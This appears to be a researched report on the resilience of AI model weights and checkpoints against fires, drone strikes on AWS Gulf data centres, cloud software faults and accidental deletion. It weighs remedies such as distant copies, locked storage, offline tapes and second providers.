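The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, May 2026) reports that major data-centre fires have become gradually more frequent in recent years. It names lithium-ion batteries as a clear contributing factor, but adds that the rapid construction of new data centres may explain part of the rise. After a battery fire at Pangyo, south of Seoul, in October 2022, the institute's *Major data center fire highlights criticality of IT services* counted 14 high-profile outages since 2020 caused by fires or fire-suppression systems, and found no increase relative to the number of data centres. The two findings can both be true, since more buildings will have more fires even if each one is as safe as before.

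In October 2026, the trade press reported that data-centre fires and power failures had doubled since 2024. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* relies on an online register that compiles incidents largely from news stories. A typical entry, Energy Incident Register's *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026), draws on a report in India Today and is labelled "provisional". ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) gives the register's data-centre counts as 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to mid-October, out of 93 since 2010. Fires and overheating accounted for 52 of the 93, and the register classed 18 of those as major. Battery rooms and uninterruptible power supplies were the most common origin, with 22 incidents.

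The total rose to 174 soon after publication, but only 3 of the 81 added incidents dated from 2024 or later, so the editors were evidently still filling in older years. The additions cut the share of incidents since 2010 that happened in 2024 or later from half to 29%. The jump from 2024 to 2025 remains, because even if all three recent additions belonged to 2024, that year would have 11 incidents against 20 in 2025. But the editors may not have searched 2024 thoroughly, and a count based on news stories also rises when journalists take more interest in data centres. The increase is therefore weak evidence that any given building has become more dangerous.

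The risk of a major fire at any one site is small. Eighteen fires in almost seventeen years is about one a year, and the world has roughly 10,000 data centres, so the yearly chance for each would be around 1 in 10,000. The register certainly omits some fires, so the true figure could be several times higher, but that would still be far below the 1% used in the earlier examples.

Power failures are much more common than fires, but they usually cause downtime rather than data loss. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, 45% of operators who described their most recent serious incident blamed power, down from 54% a year earlier. With only 96 answers, the drop could easily be chance. The evidence for a longer-term decline in outages is stronger. Half of operators reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years, compared with 74% in 2020. Donnellan and colleagues also found more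 outages caused by fire-suppression systems, possibly because more sites have them and some go off by accident.

AI training sites may not follow the industry's average. Donnellan and colleagues write that some large ones went up quickly, with designs similar to cryptocurrency mines and relatively little protection against failure, although newer sites seem to have more. Bizo (2026), in *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks*, warns that some current server designs, and probably future high-voltage ones, again place lithium-ion batteries close to the computing equipment, as at Daejeon. A fire there is difficult to contain, and the water needed to cool burning cells can ruin nearby hardware. In June 2026, a fire that started in a dedicated battery room still caused extensive damage at a data centre in New Delhi, and possibly some loss of data.

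### What a developer might call too large to copy

No developer could reasonably give the ministry's excuse for final weights, which fit on one disk. The other products of a training run are a different matter. Take a model with a trillion parameters, trained for 90 days with a full checkpoint every hour:

| What the developer keeps | Size | Compared with the G-Drive | 30-terabyte disks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
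| Final weights | 2 TB | 0.2% | 1 |
| Weights alone, saved once a day | 180 TB | 21% | 6 |
| One full checkpoint a day | 1,260 TB | 1.5 times | 42 |
| ByteDance's largest dataset | 6,000 TB | 7 times | 200 |
| Every hourly checkpoint | 30,240 TB | 35 times | 1,008 |

The disk counts are for one copy with no spares. A 100-gigabit link could easily carry the hourly checkpoints to another site, since each would arrive well before the next was due, but the stored checkpoints would accumulate. Most teams would delete the majority anyway, and the finished model would still be usable without the rest. Old checkpoints matter when a team discovers late that a fault began in week three, or wants to find out when the model acquired a particular behaviour. Repeating the run to recreate them would cost far more than a thousand disks.

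Log sizes are harder to estimate, because a record of the training error at each step is tiny, but a complete record of everything a model wrote while practising tasks could be enormous. Training data varies in how hard it is to replace. A team can download much of its web text again, though pages change and disappear. It can't easily recreate the answers and ratings it paid people to write, which take up very little space.

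So a developer unwilling to copy 30 petabytes can still copy the parts it could not replace, starting with the smallest. The G-Drive had no such partial copy. If NIRS had let the officials who used the drive choose just a tenth of it to copy, those officials would have kept 86 terabytes of their most important work.

The risk to secrecy depends more on the number of sites than on the number of files. If a distant vault already holds the final weights, storing last month's checkpoints there gives a thief little more of value, whereas storing them in a second vault creates another place to break into. Human-written data and code are also sensitive, but a thief would have to repeat the training before running the model from them.

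## Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres, March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has one region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain, each with three availability zones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and US allies in the Gulf. By the morning of 2 March, drones had damaged three of Amazon's data centres. Six months later Amazon gave up on recovering some of its customers' data.

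According to the status messages AWS (2026) posted during the outage, "objects" hit a data centre in one of the UAE zones at about 16:30 local time on 1 March and started a fire. The fire service cut mains and generator power while it fought the fire. The other two zones worked normally for the rest of that day. Amazon advised customers to start replacement machines in those zones or in another region, and said that customers already running across several zones were unaffected.

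That reassurance no longer held twelve hours later. At 08:56 Bahrain time on 2 March, Amazon reported errors in one zone of the Bahrain region. Three minutes later it reported new problems in the UAE, where a second zone had lost power. Customers who had followed the advice to move within the UAE region had an even chance of having moved to that zone.

Amazon first mentioned drones early on 3 March, about 36 hours after the first strike. It then confirmed that drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third facility, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, debris from a downed drone caused the damage in Bahrain.

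### What stopped working, and for how long

With two of its three zones down, the UAE region could not start any new virtual machines, although those already running in the third zone mostly kept going. Amazon's file storage service, S3, and its database service, DynamoDB, on which many other services depend, returned errors at high rates. The website and command-line tools that customers use to control their machines also failed. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* counted about 60 affected services on 2 March. The AWS log eventually listed more than a hundred in each region, including the backup service, Elastic Disaster Recovery, and the service that holds customers' encryption keys. A customer whose only key was in Bahrain would have been unable to decrypt a copy of their data stored in Europe.

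The ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down, and several large UAE banks reported outages. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the bank outages to the strikes. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, written at the time, called the connection unclear.

Amazon's forecasts for the UAE region grew steadily worse:

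| Date of message | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Never, for data held only in the first zone hit; work continuing on the other two |

Bahrain lost only one zone at first but fared worse overall. On 23 March drones disrupted the region again. Amazon confirmed this to the press, but w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found that the public status page still showed an update from 3 March. Amazon had switched to messaging affected customers directly, so the best public record of the following weeks comes from companies that rented its machines. The software company Kong, which had a service in Bahrain, reported rising errors on 23 March in *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). The database company MongoDB wrote in *Impaired Cluster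 Operations* (2026) that its Bahrain systems might not work normally on 26 March and were not operating at all by 1 April. It could offer no way to recover data stored only there.

AWS dates the loss of Bahrain's second zone to April. In September it announced that it could not restore anything held only in that region, because the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Most customers had already left the region. AWS had urged them from 2 March to copy their data elsewhere, and they had about three weeks between the first damage in Bahrain and the renewed disruption. A team that had already prepared a transfer route had ample time to send its checkpoints abroad. Customers whose data was only in the first UAE zone had no warning. In mid-November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted.

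### Why three zones were not enough

Amazon designed S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone. When the first UAE zone lost power, S3 kept working as intended. It began to fail only when the second zone also failed.

A simplified layout shows how a storage service can have this limit. Suppose the software cuts a file into six pieces, computes three more from them, and puts three pieces in each of three zones. Any six of the nine pieces can rebuild the file. This takes 1.5 times the space of the original, compared with three times for a full copy in every zone. The file survives the loss of one zone, which leaves six pieces, but not the loss of two, which leaves only three, even if every disk in the last zone still works.

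Computing capacity has a similar limit. If three equal zones share the work and one fails, each of the others has to do 50% more work. If two fail, the last one has to do three times its normal work, which is possible only if at least two-thirds of its capacity was idle. Hardly any company pays for that much idle equipment, and AWS reported shortages in the remaining zones even after the first strike.

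The design is sensible protection against accidents. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing at least two of the three would be about 0.03%, or once in 3,400 years. But an attacker chooses its targets and can attack another site after hitting the first. The following table compares an accident that destroys one of three sites with an attack that destroys two.

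| Where the data is | Chance of losing it if an accident destroys one site | If an attacker destroys two sites at random | If the attacker knows where the data is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy at one site | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Full copies at two sites | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Pieces at all three, any two sites needed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Full copies at all three sites | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two copies are enough to survive a single accident, but surviving an attack requires more full copies than the number of sites the attacker can destroy. In the Gulf, nobody could reliably estimate the maximum for that number. According to 404 Media, Emirati forces counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones fired at the UAE in the opening days of the war. A fourth zone in the UAE would also have been within their range. In the terms of the beta-factor model, the war is the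 shared cause of failure, and adding sites exposed to it doesn't reduce it.

Hiding copies of the weights protects them only from an attacker who doesn't know where they are. Copies are easier to hide than a training campus, which is visible from space, because a storage server can sit unnoticed in an ordinary office.

### Far enough apart, but in the same war

Amazon does not publish the addresses of its data centres, but Manama, the capital of Bahrain, is about 430 km from Abu Dhabi and 485 km from Dubai in a straight line. The two regions are therefore more than twice as far apart as the 200 km that Germany's BSI recommends between redundant sites. A customer who kept one copy in Bahrain and another in the first UAE zone would have met that recommendation and still lost both copies.

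BSI's figure does not account for military attack. The area at risk from an attack depends on the range of the weapons and on whom the attacker is willing to hit. Published estimates of the range of the Shahed-136, Iran's best-known long-range attack drone, run from about 1,000 to 2,500 km, and even the lowest puts both regions within reach of Iran. Frankfurt is more than 3,000 km from the nearest part of Iran, which helps explain Amazon's advice on 2 March to recover into other regions, "ideally in Europe". Later messages also suggested the United States and Asia Pacific.

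Placing sites out of range works against Iran, but it would not work against China or Russia, whose intercontinental missiles can reach any data centre on Earth. Spreading sites across several countries can still offer some protection from those states, because attacking several countries at once is a much larger decision than attacking one. That protection depends on politics, so no specific distance guarantees it.

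### Iran's reasons and its further threats

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military. The Iranian news agency Fars wrote that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) says the US military does run some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. Nobody outside has established whether the strikes interrupted any of this work. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's explanation.

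The claim that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted is open to some doubt, since the drone came down near the building without hitting it. The two direct hits in the UAE are better evidence of intent. Intent matters less to a customer choosing where to keep backups, because the same war can damage sites in both countries, whether by aimed drones or stray debris.

About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf, alongside arms manufacturers. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that Kahn describes as the largest planned AI facility outside the United States. Help Net Security notes that the threatened strike did not happen.

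A developer's own business can affect this risk. A data centre that runs AI models for an army is a more attractive target than one that serves only shops and banks, and all weights stored there are exposed to the same danger, whether or not the army uses them.

### Copies abroad

The obvious way to protect files is to keep a full copy outside the war zone. A 14-terabyte checkpoint costs roughly $320 a month to store at about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, a common list price for cloud storage. Standby machines able to take over the work cost far more, and users notice the delay when the machines are far away. Dubai is about 4,800 km from Frankfurt, so a round trip takes at least 48 milliseconds. Many of the cables between the Gulf and Europe go through the Red Sea, where Kahn counts seventeen submarine cables and where Yemen's Houthi movement was again threatening attacks. A team that waits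 for a crisis before copying its files may therefore find the route slow or closed.

Christian objects that many banks, hospitals and public agencies must keep their data inside the country. They could not lawfully move it to a working region, so they had to risk either losing it or being heavily fined. Christian thinks governments may eventually change these rules. A foreign copy also comes under the host government's legal powers. Christian also suggests using a second cloud company, with the main system on AWS in the Gulf and an emergency one on Microsoft's or Google's cloud in Europe. This would also guard against a fault in Amazon's own software, but a developer storing unreleased weights this way would have to trust the staff and security of two companies.

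The layout in pieces offers a partial way around this cost in secrecy. Cryptographers know how to split a file among n sites so that any k of them can rebuild it while fewer than k learn nothing about its contents. A thief then has to break into k sites. An attacker who wants to destroy the file has to hit n − k + 1. With three sites the choices are:

| Sites needed to rebuild the file | Sites a thief must break into | Sites an attacker must destroy |
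|---|---|---|
| 1 (full copies everywhere) | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The two right-hand columns always add up to four, so with a fixed number of sites, any gain in secrecy reduces survival by the same amount. A fourth site would raise the total to five. The method suits only an archive, because a site that runs or trains the model needs all the weights in usable form.

### Smaller sites, thicker walls and air defence

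Another proposal, made by Wolde-Lule in *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don’t help*, is to spread computing over many small "edge" data centres close to their users. Wolde-Lule is a director at Prism Power Group and may have a commercial interest in what data centres build next, but the idea has merit for models that are already trained. Help Net Security describes a standard AI cabinet with 32 processors. If each has 80 gigabytes of memory, the cabinet can just hold a model with 2 terabytes of weights, so one room could still serve some customers after the large sites were lost. But each room would also hold a complete copy of the weights that a thief could steal, so a company would have to guard hundreds of rooms as well as it guards a campus.

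Training is much harder to split up. Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, draws an estimated 751 megawatts of direct power. Replacing it with 10-megawatt sites would take about 75, each with its own grid connection, cooling, staff and fast links to all the others. An attacker would then need many more drones, but ordinary failures would also be much more frequent.

Hardening makes a site more difficult to damage without moving it. Data centres already have fences, cameras and guards to stop people on the ground, but their chillers and generators usually stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, points out that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole centre offline. Walls and roofs over this equipment would help against small drones, but chillers have to release heat to the outside air, so an operator can't simply bury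 them. Protection against a ballistic missile would have to be far stronger. Model weights are much easier to shelter, because a storage server holding them could sit in the basement of another building or a disused mine for a tiny fraction of the cost of armouring a campus.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested missile defence for data centres in the region. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, about 2% of Epoch AI's $44 billion figure for a gigawatt campus. Running costs are a worse problem, because a Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million and a Shahed drone some tens of thousands of dollars, so defenders need cheaper weapons for drones. Companies also can't buy and fire such missiles themselves, and would need a government willing to place scarce batteries around a private building. The UAE already had air defences,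 but drones still reached two of Amazon's sites. If debris caused the damage in Bahrain, shooting a drone down close to the building was not enough to protect it.

Keeping a copy of the weights out of range is cheaper and more dependable than armouring the site that holds them. A training campus has no spare, so a developer can best protect it by choosing, before construction, a country unlikely to be attacked by anyone nearby. Cheap energy and abundant funding have drawn AI companies to the Gulf, but since March 2026 they have had to weigh those advantages against the cost of air defence and the risk of losing the site.

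### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists have argued that the vulnerability of training sites could discourage governments from racing for a decisive lead in AI, because they would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state came close to building an AI far more capable than people, rivals would fear that it might use the AI to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Rivals could accept neither outcome. To prevent both, they could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, go on to open attacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centre.

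Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear to one another and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics doubt the analogy with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody can see. This scheme depends on striking first, at a project whose progress is mostly hidden. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the difficulty of observing that progress. A government that misjudges it may strike too late, or may start a war over a project that was no threat. Threats of covert sabotage are also hard to make credible, because nobody can attribute them. Defenders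 can reply that deterrence has never required certainty, and that even a moderate chance of losing a campus worth tens of billions of dollars might make a government cautious.

The Gulf strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would attack data centres to halt a rival's AI training, because Iran was retaliating in a war already under way and was not trying to stop a training run. The strikes did confirm that fairly cheap weapons can put a modern data centre out of action for many months. Help Net Security describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which two countries build up their own computing, power, water, data and workforce while degrading each other's. The model maps these relationships without simulating them numerically, so it can't settle whether two such rivals would restrain each other or fight.

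Storing copies elsewhere and spreading training across several sites both weaken the threat of sabotage, but by different amounts. If a developer sends each checkpoint to a distant vault, bombing the campus destroys perhaps an hour of training progress. It also destroys the machines, which a developer with only one campus may need years to replace. If the developer has four equal campuses that can all work on the same run, losing one makes the rest of the training take a third longer. A rival would have to hit most of them to cause a long delay.

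Whether dispersing an AI project makes the world safer depends on whether the threat of sabotage prevents wars or causes them. During the Cold War, missile submarines are usually thought to have made a surprise attack less tempting because they guaranteed retaliation. Missile defences threatened to remove the other side's ability to retaliate, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union limited them by treaty in 1972. A dispersed AI project is more like missile defences, because it protects what the rival wants to be able to stop. Dispersal is therefore worrying if the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, but welcome if that threat is likely to cause wars, since an attack that achieves little is less tempting.

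A rival can delay a model by destroying the machines training it. Once training ends, if the developer has hidden copies of the weights in several countries, no attack on the campus can undo the result. A rival who knows this has a reason to attack earlier, when it is least sure what the project will produce.

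## Software faults and a deletion that crossed regions: UniSuper and the cloud outages of 2025

Unlike Iran's drones, which could reach only the sites within their range, a command inside a cloud company's own software isn't limited by distance. In May 2024, such a command deleted the main computing environment of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members and over A$135 billion invested.

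UniSuper rented a private cloud, a set of machines reserved for one customer, from Google. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff set it up in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool then applied a default that nobody knew about, which set the cloud to be deleted automatically after one year. Google normally sends a warning only before deletions that the customer has requested, so UniSuper got none. Its online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

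In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) wrote that it had "duplication in two geographies" and had lost both. Google later wrote that the deletion hit one private cloud, spread over two availability zones in a single region, not two regions. Google's later account is probably right, since UniSuper's page now refers readers to it as a clarification. Putting more distance between the two halves would not have helped, because the software deleted the whole private cloud regardless of where its machines were.

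The two accounts also differ on which backups made the recovery possible. The joint statement mentions copies with "an additional service provider". Google mentions copies in its own storage service, in the same region as the deleted machines, and backup software from another company. Both may be true. In Strasbourg, customers lost backups because they were too close to the originals. UniSuper's copies in Google's storage were also nearby, but they survived because a separate system controlled them and the deletion applied to a different service. If Google had closed UniSuper's whole account, those copies could have been lost too, leaving only the ones elsewhere.

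### Google, 12 June 2025

As far as the companies reported, the big outages of 2025 destroyed no customer's archive, but they show how a fault spreads from one region to others. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on the first of them in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer is authorised and within its usage quota. Each region runs its own copy of the program, which reads from that region's database. On 29 May Google added a quota check, releasing the code region by region and watching for problems. None appeared, because the new code ran only when the database held a certain kind of policy record, and no such record existed yet.

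A quota record with some blank fields was added at about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June. Google's first summary called the change an automated update. Quotas apply worldwide, so the databases in every region copied the record within seconds. Service Control then tried to use a missing value and crashed in every region at once. When it restarted, it read the same record and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new check everywhere within 40. But in the Iowa region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google (2025) put the whole incident at three hours. Some services took longer. The last, which runs customers' AI models, recovered about seven and a half hours after the start, according to status messages collected in Pingoru's *Multiple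 GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

Machines already running kept running. But the affected services included identity checks, storage and key management, so a customer could have had trouble reading an encrypted file in any region. Google's public status page also ran on the failed system, and Google took about an hour to post the first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud.

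### Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon's outage started in one region, northern Virginia, with a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two processes happen to finish. It affected Amazon's database service, DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. Addresses change as machines come and go, so Amazon had automated the updates. One program, the Planner, wrote lists of current addresses, called plans. Three others, the Enactors, each in a different availability zone, put those plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

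1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and started applying it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached the region's main address record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor had begun its usual clean-up, which deletes plans many generations old. It deleted the one its partner had just put into effect, and with it every address in the record.
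5. With the active plan missing, none of the Enactors could apply another, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

Amazon ran three Enactors so that the system would survive the loss of a zone, but a single Enactor couldn't have caused this fault, which involved two of them. Redundancy prevents some failures but can introduce others, because the duplicates have to coordinate.

The record went blank at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October. Customers could use DynamoDB again by 02:40 the next day, but the disruption lasted until 14:20. Amazon's system for renting out virtual machines keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage, those leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB recovered, so many servers needed new leases at once that each attempt timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers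 eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the machines that managed the leases, then had to clear a second backlog of network settings for new virtual machines.

Virtual machines that customers had started before the outage were unaffected, so a training run on them could have continued until it needed a replacement machine. Attempts to launch new machines failed or were unreliable for nearly eleven hours. A run interrupted as often as Meta's Llama 3 run would have had three or four interruptions in that time, and the team would have needed spare machines already running.

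Other regions had narrower problems. Some customers could not sign in to the website that controls their machines, even if those machines were on another continent. Redshift, Amazon's service for analysing large datasets, looked up the user groups of customers with a common type of login in Virginia, so it rejected their queries in every region for about an hour and a half. Customers also could not open support cases for almost three hours. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but it blocked legitimate customers because a program that supplied account details was returning invalid responses.

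Geographic separation did keep data available. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still read and write to those copies, although changes took a long time to replicate to and from Virginia.

### One control plane, many regions

Both outages disabled the control plane, the software that directs the machines, but left most of the machines intact. Cloud companies try to keep a control-plane failure from stopping everything. AWS, for example, separates the part of its identity service that checks logins from the part that changes them. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role and changing a password under the second part. A team that waits until an outage to create an emergency account may therefore be unable to create it.

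Some of these control functions run in only one region, even when the customer's data is stored in several. AWS re:Post, Amazon's advice site for customers, notes that creating or deleting a storage bucket (a named container for files) in any region depends on Virginia, where Amazon checks that no other customer has the same name. Changing the rules for copying one bucket to another also depends on Virginia. During an outage there, a developer that wanted to start sending checkpoints to Frankfurt might be unable to create a bucket to receive them. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* warns of the same problem with redirecting users, since the obvious way to steer traffic out of Virginia relies on a system located there.

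A physical accident can spread this way too. In April 2023, water leaked into a Google data centre in Paris. Google Cloud reported that some pages and commands of its control website then stopped working worldwide until engineers removed Paris from the list of regions the site tried to contact.

The usual remedy is static stability, which means designing a system to keep working, without changes, while the things it depends on are down. For a backup of model weights, that means having the copy, the login and the decryption key in place beforehand, and a machine that can read the file already running.

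Fast replication is the other way a fault can reach both sites, and the remedy is less obvious. Copying a checkpoint quickly reduces the work a fire could destroy, but software that keeps two sites identical will copy a deletion or a damaged file just as quickly. After the June 2025 outage, Google promised to spread replicated data in stages, with time to find mistakes. A storage system can be more selective. It can copy new files everywhere at once, since adding a file destroys nothing, and delay deletions and replacements for days. This rule suits finished weights especially well because nobody needs to edit them.

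Blank values are a particular risk. UniSuper's missing setting led to a deletion, and Google's blank policy fields crashed a worldwide service. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a clean-up program at the network company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it. A developer can require software to reject a blank in any command that deletes weights, and can also forbid any command from deleting more than one copy in a day. Both rules take little effort to add, but someone still has to make sure that every tool follows them.

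### How a developer could lose every copy

A fifteen-hour outage is expensive for a company that is training a model or serving customers, but it hardly matters for stored weights, which will be the same the next day. Permanent loss would require something closer to UniSuper's deletion, which could happen to files on different continents in several ways.

The simplest way to lose copies in several regions at once is through an account with permission to delete all of them. Its user could delete them by mistake, a thief could use the account to delete them, or the provider could close the account, rightly or wrongly. Code Spaces, a company that stored other companies' source code, shut down in June 2014 after an intruder in its Amazon account deleted most of its data and backups. The backups counted as off-site, but the same account could reach them.

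If copies of the weights share an encryption key, that key is another single point of failure. When the key service goes down, as Google's did in June 2025, the weights are unreadable for only a few hours. If the key is deleted, the loss is permanent. Amazon therefore waits at least seven days before carrying out a deletion request, but this protects only customers who notice the request in time to cancel it.

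Checkpoints can also be wrong before anyone copies them. A faulty chip may produce bad numbers without reporting an error, or a bug may save only part of the optimizer's data. If each new checkpoint replaces the last, the distant site soon holds the same bad file as the main one. Comparing hashes doesn't reveal the problem, because the copies match. To recover, the developer has to notice that the model is behaving oddly and still have a checkpoint from before the fault.

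How long a team keeps old checkpoints therefore matters more than how many sites hold them. A team that saves every hour and keeps only the last 24 checkpoints has no good copy left if it takes two days to notice a fault. To avoid this without keeping every checkpoint, a team on a 90-day run could keep hourly checkpoints for the past day, daily ones for the rest of the past month and weekly ones before that. That makes about 62 checkpoints, or 868 terabytes at 14 terabytes each, compared with more than 30,000 terabytes for the full set. If the team found a fault three weeks late, it would then lose those three weeks of training and at most one more day.

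Finally, identical machines can fail together. In November 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned customers that some of its solid-state disks would fail permanently after exactly 32,768 hours of use, about three years and nine months, unless they installed new firmware (the software built into the disk). Data on the failed disks would be unrecoverable. Two sites on opposite sides of the world that had switched on these disks on the same day could have lost both copies within an hour of each other. In the beta-factor model, this risk belongs to the shared term.

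### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator installs a change at one site and watches it before moving on to the next. This catches faults that appear quickly. For 49 minutes in September 2025, about a fifth of requests to Google's system for running language models failed with an error saying the model could not be found. Google (2025) then decided that its most critical models should get updates in the last waves of a rollout. A developer could protect its stored weights in the same way by updating the backup site weeks after the main one.

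Microsoft's outage of November 2026 shows the weakness of this method. In July, Microsoft began installing a Windows fix on the servers through which users reach its email service. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) says the rollout went through the normal stages over several weeks, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But the fix contained a defect that froze servers under certain heavy loads. Laboratory tests had missed it, partly because they tended to use machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder.

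On 12 November the email servers came under enough load to trigger the fault. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, had moved onto these servers, planned maintenance had reduced their number, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. As servers froze, software redirected their users to healthy ones, which then froze too. At the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft couldn't quickly reverse a change that old with its normal tools. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage lasted almost 24 hours and affected 74 countries. Haranas names OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected organisations.

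A longer wait between stages would have caught this defect only if it had lasted more than three months, and few companies could wait that long. A longer wait would also leave known security holes open at the last sites. Some changes can't wait at all. For example, every site has to reject a stolen password immediately. Using different software at the backup site would protect more reliably against a dormant fault, but the company would have to learn and secure a second system.

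### Copies that are harder to destroy

The other remedies accept that faults will get through and try to keep one copy out of their way. None protects against everything:

| Kind of copy | Main account deleted | Latest checkpoint is corrupt | Only key lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic copy in another region, same account | Lost | Also corrupt | Unreadable |
| Locked copies, same account | Possibly lost | Older ones survive | Unreadable |
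| Automatic copy with a second provider, separate administrators | Survives | Also corrupt | Unreadable |
| Offline copy | Survives | Survives if made earlier | Unreadable |

The storage system refuses to change or delete a locked copy for a set period. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, Object Lock, even the customer's chief administrator cannot shorten that period. This would stop most intruders and nearly all mistakes, but Amazon will still delete the files if the customer closes the whole account. The lock is also software run by the provider, so a fault in the lock or in an internal tool could allow the files to be deleted. Locking the 868 terabytes of checkpoints would cost about $20,000 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte.

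A locked copy is also harder to keep secret. If the developer learns that a spy can reach the site, it can't delete the locked copy there. It can destroy the key, which has the same effect if no one has already stolen the key. But then anyone who can destroy the key can make the locked copy unusable, so the developer again has to trust whoever controls the key.

An offline copy, on a tape or disk disconnected from any network, avoids this problem because no command can reach it. In February 2011 a faulty update to Google's storage software deleted the messages of about 0.02% of Gmail users. Google kept several copies in different data centres, but the update deleted them all. Google restored the mail from tape, which took longer than switching to another data centre would have. A full 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on one LTO-9 tape, a common type that holds 18 terabytes, and takes almost ten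 hours to write. Restoring from tape recovers only what was saved on the last one, which is a drawback for a training run that saves every hour but not for finished weights.

A remote hacker can't reach weights stored on a tape in a safe, but a guard or courier could carry the tape out in a pocket. Encrypting the tape makes it useless to a thief who lacks the key, but the developer then has to keep the key safe. A typical key is 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters on a slip of paper and stored in a different safe. The developer can also split the key among several people to make theft harder. Amazon's key service does not release the keys it creates, so a developer that wants a paper copy has to create its own key and import it.

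After the UniSuper deletion, ITPro's *‘Multi-cloud all the way’* argued that customers shouldn't depend on a single cloud provider. This is good advice for storage, as long as different people administer the two accounts and neither group can delete the other's copy. A second provider protects against the first provider's mistakes, but an administrator who holds both passwords could still delete both copies by mistake.

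A second provider can protect a running service less than it appears to. Railway, a company that runs other companies' software, used Google, Amazon and its own hardware. On 19 May 2026 an automated process at Google wrongly suspended Railway's account, along with many others. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), programs on Amazon's machines and on Railway's own kept running, but the directory that told incoming traffic where to find them was at Google. Once the stored copies of that directory expired, nobody could reach any of the programs.

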